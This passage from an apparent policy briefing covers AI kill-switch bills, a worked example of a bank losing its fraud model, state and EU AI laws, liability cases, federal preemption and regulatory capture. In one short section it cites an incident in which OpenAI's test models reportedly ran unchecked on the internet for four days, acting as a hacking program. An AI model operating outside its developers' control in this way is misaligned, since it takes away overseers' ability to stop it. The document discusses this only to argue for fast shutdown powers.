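The bill had stalled by 20 September, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026), and has shown no public sign of progress since. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, as ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports. Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch as part of it, so a state might act before Congress does.

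Frazier (2026) complains in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would trigger these switches, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does name an official and list some incidents, but it is vaguer about how much to turn off, which matters most to a company using the model for something harmless.

### A bank that loses its model

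An example with numbers shows how much preparation matters. The figures are invented.

A bank's older software flags 600 suspicious payments an hour, day and night, and holds them until they are checked. A rented frontier model checks each one within seconds. It clears 90% of them and sends the other 60 an hour to the bank's staff, who can check up to 200 an hour. That leaves some room for busy days.

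The model is switched off at seven on a Friday evening. All 600 payments an hour then go to staff, who can handle 200, so the queue grows by 400 an hour. The bank has no substitute and takes three days to choose, test and approve one, which is fast for a bank. By then 28,800 payments are waiting. If staff have handled payments in the order they arrived, some customers have waited two days for a payment to go through.

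The new model clears the queue quickly but refers one payment in ten to the staff, who need another 21 hours to catch up.

Now suppose the bank had already tested a second supplier's model and could switch in an hour. Only 400 payments would build up, and staff would catch up about 17 minutes after the new model started. The bank would have to pay for the second contract and keep testing a model it rarely uses, but its customers would barely notice the shutdown.

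An older model from the same developer is a cheaper backup. Assume the bank can switch to it in an hour too, but its judgements are less certain, so it refers 30% of payments to staff. The staff then get 180 new payments an hour, just under their limit of 200. They take six hours to clear the small queue from the first hour, and a busy Saturday could put them behind again.

The bank could also call in more people. If it doubles its staff after four hours, they can check 400 payments an hour, but 600 still arrive each hour, so the queue reaches 15,200 after three days. Extra staff help less than a manager might expect, because the bank designed the process for a machine to do most of the checking.

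A better manual plan is to check fewer payments. Suppose only a third of the suspicious payments are for more than $500, and the bank checks those and lets the smaller ones through. The staff can handle 200 an hour, so no queue forms. If 2% of the smaller payments are fraudulent and the average theft is $100, the bank loses $800 an hour, or $57,600 over three days.

That is a trivial amount for a big bank, and probably less than the cost of making thousands of honest customers wait. It might soon grow, though, since thieves who noticed the change would start sending many payments just under $500.

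| The bank's preparation | Longest queue | Time until the staff catch up | Would it have worked on 12 June? | Would it have worked on 3 September? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28,800 payments | Nearly four days | No | Waiting would have been enough |
| A tested model from a second supplier | 400 | About an hour and a quarter | Yes | Only if the second supplier was still working |
| A tested older model from the same developer | 400 | About seven hours | Yes | Doubtful |
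| Twice as many staff after four hours | 15,200 | A little over three days | Only partly | No, because they would have arrived too late |
| Checking only payments over $500 | None | No wait | Yes, with some losses to fraud | Yes, with some losses to fraud |

An outage as long as Grok's in September would have left about 1,450 payments waiting at the unprepared bank. Staff would have caught up about an hour after the model returned. A bank with no plan could therefore get through such an outage and wrongly conclude that it didn't need one.

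The example partly supports Bailey's warning. The shutdown creates a problem that the unprepared bank didn't have that morning. But the bank can remove most of this risk itself, and a tested backup would help it more than a day's warning. With 24 hours' notice, it would still have needed two more days to approve a substitute.

The main dangers for the council's members are probably lost money and unhappy customers. An order against OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't switch off GM's driver assistance or Deere's sprayers. If United lost the model that drafts its messages about delays, employees could write shorter ones themselves. JPMorgan relies more on outside developers' models, but it already uses models from more than one developer.

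A shutdown could be worse if many companies were using the same model, because they might all switch to the same backup at once and overload it. Each company's plan would then fail, even though it was sensible on its own. There is no evidence that this happened in June, but Fable 5 was new, so few companies can have depended on it. No single bank can solve this problem, because it doesn't know which backups the others have chosen, but regulators could ask them all.

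### The case for switching off quickly

Deployers want warning of a shutdown, but a dangerous model can do harm during the warning period. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models were active on the internet for four days without anyone stopping them, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the AI industry to a car with an accelerator and no brake, in remarks to the BBC that Lieu's office also published.

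The hacking program operated unchecked for four days, which shows that developers need to detect and stop a runaway model quickly. But we can learn much less from the incident about how to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses already use. OpenAI was still testing those models, so stopping the test wouldn't have interrupted services such as a bank's fraud checks.

Warning companies in advance could also defeat the purpose of a shutdown. If the government announced that it would withdraw a model in 24 hours because criminals could use it to break into power stations, criminals would still be able to use it that way until the deadline. Secretly telling only a few large companies would carry the same risk of leaks as staged warnings about faults.

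How quickly the government should switch off a model depends on the problem. If a model is attacking a hospital's computers, the government should switch it off at once, even if this disrupts some banks. In the June case, if Anthropic's tests were accurate, other models could do the same thing, and attackers could still have used them. A delay of a few days would then have added little risk and given customers time to prepare.

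Developers can also sometimes avoid the choice by turning off only what is dangerous. Anthropic eventually solved the June problem roughly this way, with a classifier that blocked risky requests and left the rest of the model running. Building the classifier and reaching an agreement with the government took more than two weeks. If developers already had such tools, officials would have less reason to withdraw a whole model.

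Companies that use AI also have a responsibility to prepare for losing a model, because an AI developer can fail for many ordinary reasons, from a broken data centre to bankruptcy. A bank, for example, is expected to know how it would replace an important supplier. The consultancy Gartner's *First Take* advises large companies to design their AI systems so that the business keeps running if any one supplier is forced offline. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the Indian software company AppSquadz, gave NDTV similar advice and recommended a layer of software that lets a company change models without rebuilding everything around them.

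If the government had to keep a dangerous model running because large companies hadn't bought a backup, the public would bear a risk so that those companies could save money. JPMorgan and Pfizer can afford a second supplier, but it is less reasonable to expect a small company like Legion to pay for one. Darren Guccione, the chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same frontier models and so have more to lose from a shutdown. The council's members are all large companies, so they don't have the strongest claim to protection.

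Deployers themselves sometimes want a way to stop a model quickly. TechTarget reports that some companies are writing terms similar to a kill switch into their contracts with AI suppliers. A bank whose AI agent started sending money to the wrong accounts would want to stop it within seconds, even if that disrupted its other work.

The government could also let some essential users keep a model while it cuts off everyone else. It did something like this on 26 June, when it let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again. If such a list had been ready beforehand, a payment system could have kept running from the first evening. Officials would have to decide who belonged on the list, and the developer would need to know who was using each account, which Anthropic couldn't establish in 90 minutes. Companies could help by giving the developer verified lists of their users in advance.

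## Which laws bind companies that use AI, and what could Congress change?

No general federal law on AI binds the companies that use it. They must follow older laws on discrimination, unsafe products and negligence, and new AI laws in a few states. Those that operate in Europe will also have duties under the EU's AI Act, though most don't start until December 2027. The main bill in Congress would change little of this, because it covers the developers of frontier models and expressly lets states regulate deployers.

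### What Colorado, Connecticut and the EU require

Colorado passed the country's first comprehensive AI law in 2024 and repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent high-risk systems from discriminating. The replacement, SB 26-189, drops that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and focuses on what companies tell people.

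Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). From 1 January 2027, for example, a bank that uses software to score loan applicants in Denver will have to tell them about the software before it decides. If it turns someone down, it will have 30 days to explain why, and each violation could cost it up to $20,000, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). The applicant can also correct mistakes in the data and ask for "meaningful human review".

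Rejected applicants get no new right to sue. The state attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

It is less clear how much of this applies to banks. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, published before the governor signed the bill, reports that legislators removed the old exemptions for some federally regulated companies. But according to its official summary, the final law still exempts certain organisations to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations. Federal law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, usually within 30 days, so a bank that does this might be exempt to that extent. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that the attorney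 general has until 1 January to finish the detailed rules.

Developers must document what their systems are for. The 2024 law came closer to what the council's adviser wants, as it would have required a developer that discovered its system had probably caused discrimination to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of within 90 days. The rewrite removed that requirement along with the other discrimination duties. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about over-regulation.

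Connecticut's SB 5, also from May 2026, covers many subjects, including children's safety online. For most businesses, the employment provisions are the important part, according to *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). They cover software that helps decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss. They exclude spreadsheets, spam filters, and tools that schedule shifts or monitor productivity, according to LexBlog.

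From October 2027, Connecticut employers must tell applicants and workers when they are dealing with an automated tool, unless this is obvious, and must give them a separate notice before the decision. Employers must also disclose which kinds of personal data the tool uses and where they come from, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026). Anyone the decision goes against can get an explanation, correct their data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human. New York City goes further by requiring an independent bias audit, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* (2026).

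The developer must be able to supply the information employers need to meet these requirements. An employer and a developer can also agree that the developer will give some of the notices, but ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* warns that the contract must state this expressly.

Since October 2026, a Connecticut employer accused of discrimination can't defend itself by pointing out that it used an automated system. But courts may consider whether the employer tested the system for bias, how recently, and what it did about the results, according to Littler's *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment*. The law doesn't require testing, but an employer that skips it is taking a risk.

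The EU's AI Act is more demanding. It treats hiring software and credit scoring as high-risk. Deployers of these systems must follow the developer's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. A bank that scores borrowers must also assess the effect on their fundamental rights before it starts using the system. A deployer that breaks these rules could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

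These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act mostly leaves cars, aircraft and tractors to Europe's existing safety rules.

The developer of a high-risk system must explain how accurate the system is, what risks are known and how a person should supervise it. If the developer finds that the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct or withdraw the system and inform deployers. So from December 2027, a European bank should hear from its supplier if its credit-scoring software turns out to be seriously faulty. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which already apply, don't require such a warning.

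But the same bank might receive no information about its fraud checker, because the Act's credit category excludes software that detects financial fraud. The law can also treat deployers as developers. If a bank uses a general-purpose AI system to rank loan applicants, it takes on most of the duties of a high-risk system's developer. It can demand help from the company that built the original system, unless that company had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it could do with one sentence in its terms.

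| | Colorado SB 26-189 | Connecticut SB 5 (employment rules) | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 for the rule on defences; 1 October 2027 for notices | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Decisions covered | Consequential decisions about consumers, such as loans and jobs | Hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal | Hiring, credit and other listed uses; AI in some regulated products |
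| Deployer's main duties | Give notice, explain refusals, correct data, offer human review | Give notice, explain refusals, correct data, offer human review where feasible | Follow instructions, supervise, keep logs, inform people; sometimes assess effects on rights |
| Developer's main duties to help | Document the intended uses | Have the information for the employer's notices available | Supply instructions; tell deployers when it corrects or withdraws a system that breaks the rules |

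### Who pays when AI causes harm

Most claims against companies that use AI will rest on much older laws, and the deployer is usually the first target.

Under discrimination law, an employer is responsible for its hiring decisions even if another company's software made them. An employer can break the law unintentionally if a neutral-looking practice screens out a protected group without good reason, which lawyers call "disparate impact".

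Say 1,000 people over 40 and 1,000 younger people apply to an airline, and its software passes 200 of the older applicants and 400 of the younger ones. That gap is far too large to be chance. Because this is an age case, the airline only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, a law review article, explains that in other discrimination cases the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicants can win by identifying an equally good method that the employer refused to adopt.

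An airline that rents its software may struggle to do even this, since only the supplier knows why the software's results favored one group. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still bring them.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. GM and Deere are the most exposed to it because they sell machines with AI inside. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for the harm from a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

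American courts haven't settled whether software on its own is a "product". A new EU directive counts it as one, for products sold from 9 December 2026.

Product liability law would rarely help a bank that lost money through a faulty model, because American courts generally leave purely financial losses between businesses to their contracts. If a model approved $30 million of forged payments, the bank would probably have to rely on whatever the developer had promised it.

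Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied this standard to Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered it to pay about C$800. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but an airline such as United would be unwise to try the same argument. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who built or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

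Contracts between businesses determine how they split the loss afterwards, but can't take away a customer's right to sue the bank. If the bank paid its developer $2 million a year and their contract limited the developer's liability to one year's fees, the bank would recover at most $2 million of its $30 million loss.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case about AI in hiring is against a supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's software. One rejection arrived at 1:50am, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

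Workday answered that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, ruled that Workday could still be its customers' "agent" if they had handed over their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. She relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday's AI allegedly made by itself, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*.

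The following year she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action, so that other applicants over 40 could join. Workday then argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive, but neither covers California. Judge Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing (2026) thought that commentators had exaggerated the ruling's importance. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law allows such a claim.

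On 22 June the judge also let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead. She found a sufficient connection to the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). In the latest ruling, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated against anyone.

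If Mobley won, applicants could still sue employers that use Workday, and perhaps Workday as well. Employers would have another company to share the cost, though Workday might respond by charging them more or demanding that they cover its losses.

The agency argument also leaves Workday more exposed to liability if employers let its software reject people automatically. An employer that has a manager properly review each application is less likely to discriminate, but if it does, it will find it harder to blame the supplier.

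Colorado's new law includes rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers when someone sues for discrimination under existing law.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

Under a principle called preemption, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can choose to override state laws more broadly. Suppose Congress gave lenders 30 days to explain why they refused a loan, and a state gave them ten. If the federal rule were a ceiling, lenders could take 30 days everywhere, but if it were a floor, lenders in that state would still have to explain within ten.

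The technology industry has tried and failed several times to get Congress to pass broad preemption of state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December, Congress also left preemption out of its annual defence bill.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal regulation overrides a law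 like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right about the executive order at least. Federal lawyers can challenge a state law in court under the order, but a judge would have to rule in their favor to block it.

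The administration has sometimes got its way without a court ruling. In February the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier models by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate. Colorado rewrote its AI law while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it, before any court had ruled. But Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby, had asked for a veto.

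### The Great American AI Act

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026 was the first serious attempt to combine preemption of state laws with federal safety rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the 269-page draft. It would impose duties on companies that have trained a frontier model and earn at least $500 million a year. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), states would keep their general laws and their authority over what happens once a model is in use.

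On paper, Colorado's duties on lenders and Connecticut's duties on employers would have survived. Opponents doubted that development and use could be kept separate. In a letter that appears as Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, more than 100 organisations, including unions and consumer groups, argued that a company often has to retrain a model to change its behaviour. If a state bans loan software that rejects people because of race, a developer could say that the ban regulates how it trains the software. A state with a small legal budget might stop defending the ban before a judge ruled.

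Supporters had a good answer in that example because the draft preserved civil rights laws that apply to everyone, but their answer was weaker for state laws written only for AI. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal safety framework for frontier models so far, but that its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

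Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. A "large" developer, which has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly outside audit. A "very large" developer, which has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, must also give a licensed independent assessor continuing access to its records.

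The sponsors' summary lists no duties for companies that only use AI. Those companies could read the published audits, but the audits concern catastrophes and wouldn't show whether a model can spot a forged payment.

The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. The House text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and reports to government bodies about AI incidents. But the clause has no expiry date, so states would permanently lose authority over a smaller area instead of losing it over a larger one for three years. The word "new" is ambiguous, but the summary from Rep. Trahan's office names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

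State duties on deployers would remain in force, because the bill expressly preserves states' power to regulate how deployers use AI, including through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws. The bill's definition of a developer also excludes any company that is "solely a deployer".

The word "solely" matters for the council's members. For preemption, the bill defines a developer as any company that trains or owns an AI model, even for internal use, with no minimum size. GM, Deere and JPMorgan would qualify. They would have none of the bill's safety duties, because their models are almost certainly far below the threshold, but the bill would shield them from some state rules. For example, if a state required everyone who builds AI to report safety failures to a state agency, Deere could argue that the bill cancels the requirement, although no federal duty would replace it. Deere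 would still have to follow Colorado's rules when it used AI to hire people.

States could probably also require developers to warn their business customers about ordinary faults. The preemption clause covers incident reports only when they go to a government body, and other disclosures only when they concern catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't cover a notice telling a bank to stop using a model for payments. The bill's wording about interference with how developers evaluate and release models only limits one of the exceptions and doesn't add a fourth forbidden area, though developers might cite it to oppose such a duty. If Congress didn't require these warnings, deployers could ask a state legislature to do so.

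| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | FRONTIER Act with floor preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's incident reports on frontier models | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Survives if more protective than the federal rule |
| Colorado's duties on lenders and employers | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Connecticut's notices to job applicants | Survives | Survives | Survives |
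| A duty on all AI builders to report safety failures to a state agency (hypothetical) | Open to dispute | Probably displaced | Probably survives |
| A duty on developers to warn business customers of ordinary faults (hypothetical) | Open to dispute | Probably survives | Probably survives |

A deployer could also become a frontier developer by accident. The bill counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a particular job). It is unclear whether a bank would have "trained" a frontier model if it downloaded an open model already above the threshold and fine-tuned it on payment records. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon said in October 2025 that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI. If enough of that counts as development, JPMorgan might even meet the definition of a large developer. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and officials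 could rule it out in regulations, but a bank would want a clear answer before it started fine-tuning.

### A second way to switch off a model

Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a catastrophe on the same scale as in California's SB 53.

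The secretary would start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate. Either kind of order could apply only to certain users or purposes, so a bank might keep using the AI for fraud checks while others lost access.

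This would be easier for deployers to plan around than the AI Kill Switch Act, because each order would include a timetable and the conditions for lifting it. But the developer, not deployers, would get the notice and the hearing. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a bank might have to rely on its supplier to tell it about a provisional order. An order would also normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model, so a bank that had worked closely with the developer on its own version might have to stop using that version.

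The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it might have prevented June's letter to Anthropic. But the Commerce Department could still argue that it was acting on a lesser national-security concern and use its export powers as before.

### One national rule or many

The case for a single rule is clearest for a national employer. An airline that used the same software to hire baggage handlers in Denver, Hartford and New York would have to prepare explanations for Colorado, give Connecticut's notices and commission New York City's audit. It couldn't follow only the strictest law everywhere, because the audit tests for bias, while the explanations and notices inform applicants.

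Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, raised a similar problem at a debate in Washington on 1 December. He said that states may define AI products differently and that small businesses could find it too expensive to operate in some states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports that he wants a consistent national standard and quotes him as saying that preemption is "not really an objective" for its own sake.

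Other business groups largely agree. In 2025, the US Chamber of Commerce backed the failed moratorium, and JPMorgan asked for federal law to override state AI laws. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represent technology companies, supported the June draft. Connecticut's main business association, CBIA, warned in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) that SB 5 would increase the risk of lawsuits. The council has not said whether it favours preemption, and its members' past views don't make its position clear.

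CCIA estimates that preemption would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which its chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it doesn't measure what an airline would save on compliance. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The larger number overstates the burden, since a company has to obey only the bills that pass.

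A more basic difficulty for deployers is that the proposed bills wouldn't solve the airline's problem. The airline objects to rules on the use of AI, and the FRONTIER Act leaves those to the states. To override them, Congress would have to either write its own rules for AI in hiring and lending or cancel the states' protections without replacing them.

Supporters of state laws say Congress has shown little sign of writing such rules. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them was Fiefia, the Utah Republican, who said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". States can also try different approaches, and Congress can copy those that work. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in a national law, which would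 give companies consistency without weakening anyone's rights.

The opponents' letter goes further and argues that the patchwork hasn't appeared, because the few states that have passed regulatory laws deliberately kept them consistent. Colorado's and Connecticut's laws offer some support for this. Both cover notice, explanation, correction and human review, so a company that prepares for Colorado's in January will have done much of the work of complying with Connecticut's. But New York City differs by requiring an audit, and two similar laws are weak evidence of what dozens of other legislatures will do.

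### The move to a federal floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces the original preemption clause with floor preemption. The bill would override state laws that are less protective than it is and leave more protective ones in force. The council launched the same day, but no public evidence connects the two events. In her announcement, as reproduced by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised the full text later, but she had not released it by the end of November.

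The change mainly affects developers. States could keep stricter rules on audits or incident reports, so OpenAI might have to comply with several states' rules at once. The July version already preserved deployers' duties under state law.

A floor also creates disputes over what "more protective" means. Suppose federal law requires developers to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, while a state requires a report within 24 hours but only if someone is hurt. The state's deadline is shorter but its rule covers fewer incidents, so a court might have to decide whether to compare the deadlines, the definitions or the laws as a whole.

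*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. That became more realistic after the November elections gave Democrats a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January they will control the committees and choose which bills come to a vote. A national law that simply cancels stricter state rules now looks unlikely to pass the House.

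Passing a floor would still be hard. The current bill expires with this Congress in early January, so Trahan would have to introduce it again. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump, who has pushed for light national rules, could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have.

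At the December debate, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, and Schruers expected only some movement. State legislatures may act sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Fiefia, who moves to the Utah Senate in January, plans to bring back the bill that the White House called unfixable.

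## Whose interests would the council serve?

The council would presumably serve its seven members first. Their interests overlap with the public's on some matters, such as learning quickly when a model fails, but may conflict on others, such as what a company owes a job applicant its software rejects.

No union, consumer group, AI developer or member of Congress appears to have responded publicly to the council's launch. Anyone judging the council therefore has to rely on what its members stand to gain and on how other business lobbies have behaved.

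### The case for listening to deployers

Deployers see failures that developers and officials miss. Suppose a bank's fraud checker keeps freezing the cards of people who have just moved house. The bank will notice a pattern in the complaints. The developer tested the model before release, but afterward it sees at most payment records and scores. Government evaluators mainly look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks.

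Companies that use AI also know when it falls short, and officials are unlikely to hear this from the companies that sell the models. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) includes a small survey of 105 executives. Among those whose companies had used AI to try to improve customer satisfaction, 27% reported a measurable gain, down from 52% in the previous survey.

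Deployers also have a financial reason to ask for things that developers would rather not give, such as warnings about faults. A bank may lose money if a developer doesn't disclose a fault, which the developer may be reluctant to do because it could lose sales. If everyone at a meeting in Washington sells AI, nobody there gains much by asking for these warnings. A warning that helps a bank stop forged payments also helps the bank's customers.

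This argument works best when the people harmed are customers. A passenger who gets a false explanation for a delay can fly with another airline next time, so United has a reason to care. United doesn't lose a customer when its software wrongly rejects a job applicant. Employees are in a similar position to applicants, because companies often buy AI partly to save on labour.

### What else the members might want

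The council has no reported position on liability, workers' rights or small businesses, so what follows are possibilities.

The council's members could ask Congress to make developers pay for more of the harm that AI causes. This would save the members money, and it could make AI safer in cases where the developer alone could have prevented a fault. But it would be a bad rule if it also protected a deployer, such as a bank, that had ignored a warning. Developers and deployers might even settle their differences at other people's expense, for instance by agreeing to support limits on consumers' lawsuits against either of them.

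The members could also try to weaken their duties to workers and consumers. Other business groups have already opposed such duties. In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a package of AI bills before the New York City Council. Tomkowitz (2026) argued on the Chamber's behalf in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that the bills' definitions could cover routine customer-service software, and that private lawsuits and rewards for whistleblowers would increase the risk of litigation.

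Some of the Chamber's objections were reasonable. For example, a company can't easily comply with a standard that officials haven't written yet. But without private lawsuits, a rejected applicant has to hope that a busy public lawyer takes up the case.

Business Roundtable, the association of chief executives, asked for preemption of state AI laws in its comments on the AI Action Plan, according to Just Security, and JPMorgan did the same. Preemption would remove some of the duties in those laws unless Congress replaced them. So at least one council member has sought a change that could leave consumers with less protection, though it also had the ordinary motive of wanting one set of rules.

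Small companies might have different complaints. If a law required every lender using AI to pay for a $1 million audit each year, a lender with annual revenue of $20 million would spend 5% of its revenue on compliance. JPMorgan had revenue of $57 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it takes in $1 million in less than three minutes. The bank could sincerely support the law and still benefit if smaller rivals gave up on AI.

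On other questions, large and small companies want the same thing. Just Security notes that several groups asked the White House for policies to help smaller AI developers, so that a few large ones wouldn't dominate the market. Council members would also benefit, since they would have more suppliers to choose from and more possible backups.

### Regulatory capture and what lobbying achieves

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors or raise prices, and that they are better organised than the people who pay for it.

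For example, suppose a change to a rule would save each of seven companies $10 million a year and cost each of 100 million customers 70 cents a year. The companies would gain as much in total as the customers would lose. But each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly any customer will write to Congress over 70 cents.

An industry can capture officials without bribing them if they depend on it for their facts. If the task force's incident-reporting committee learned about AI failures only from developers, it might come to share their view of what is worth reporting. Hearing from deployers as well would make this less likely, but it could also leave the committee with a view that suits big companies in general.

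Researchers disagree about how often business gets its way, partly because they study different kinds of decisions. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them from 1994 to 2001. They compared what the commenters wanted with how each rule changed between draft and final versions. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted but not what others wanted, and business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

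That doesn't prove capture, because businesses may have submitted better evidence. The rules were also fairly obscure, so few members of the public were paying attention.

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied more prominent fights in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They randomly sampled 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues for four years. Policy didn't change at all on about 60% of the issues. The side with more money won only about half the time, and having allies in senior government posts predicted success much better than money did.

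Money might still matter more than this suggests. Existing policy reflects earlier lobbying, so a rich industry often only has to prevent change. In any case, the council would probably find it harder to win a new duty for developers to warn their customers than to help block a new duty for deployers. Winning the duty to warn would benefit the public more clearly, so a public-spirited council could easily achieve less than a selfish one.

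The task force's work may also be easier to influence than a bill in Congress. Few voters will read a definition of "incident", and a technical comment from seven large companies could have a big effect.

### What Americans think of companies' use of AI

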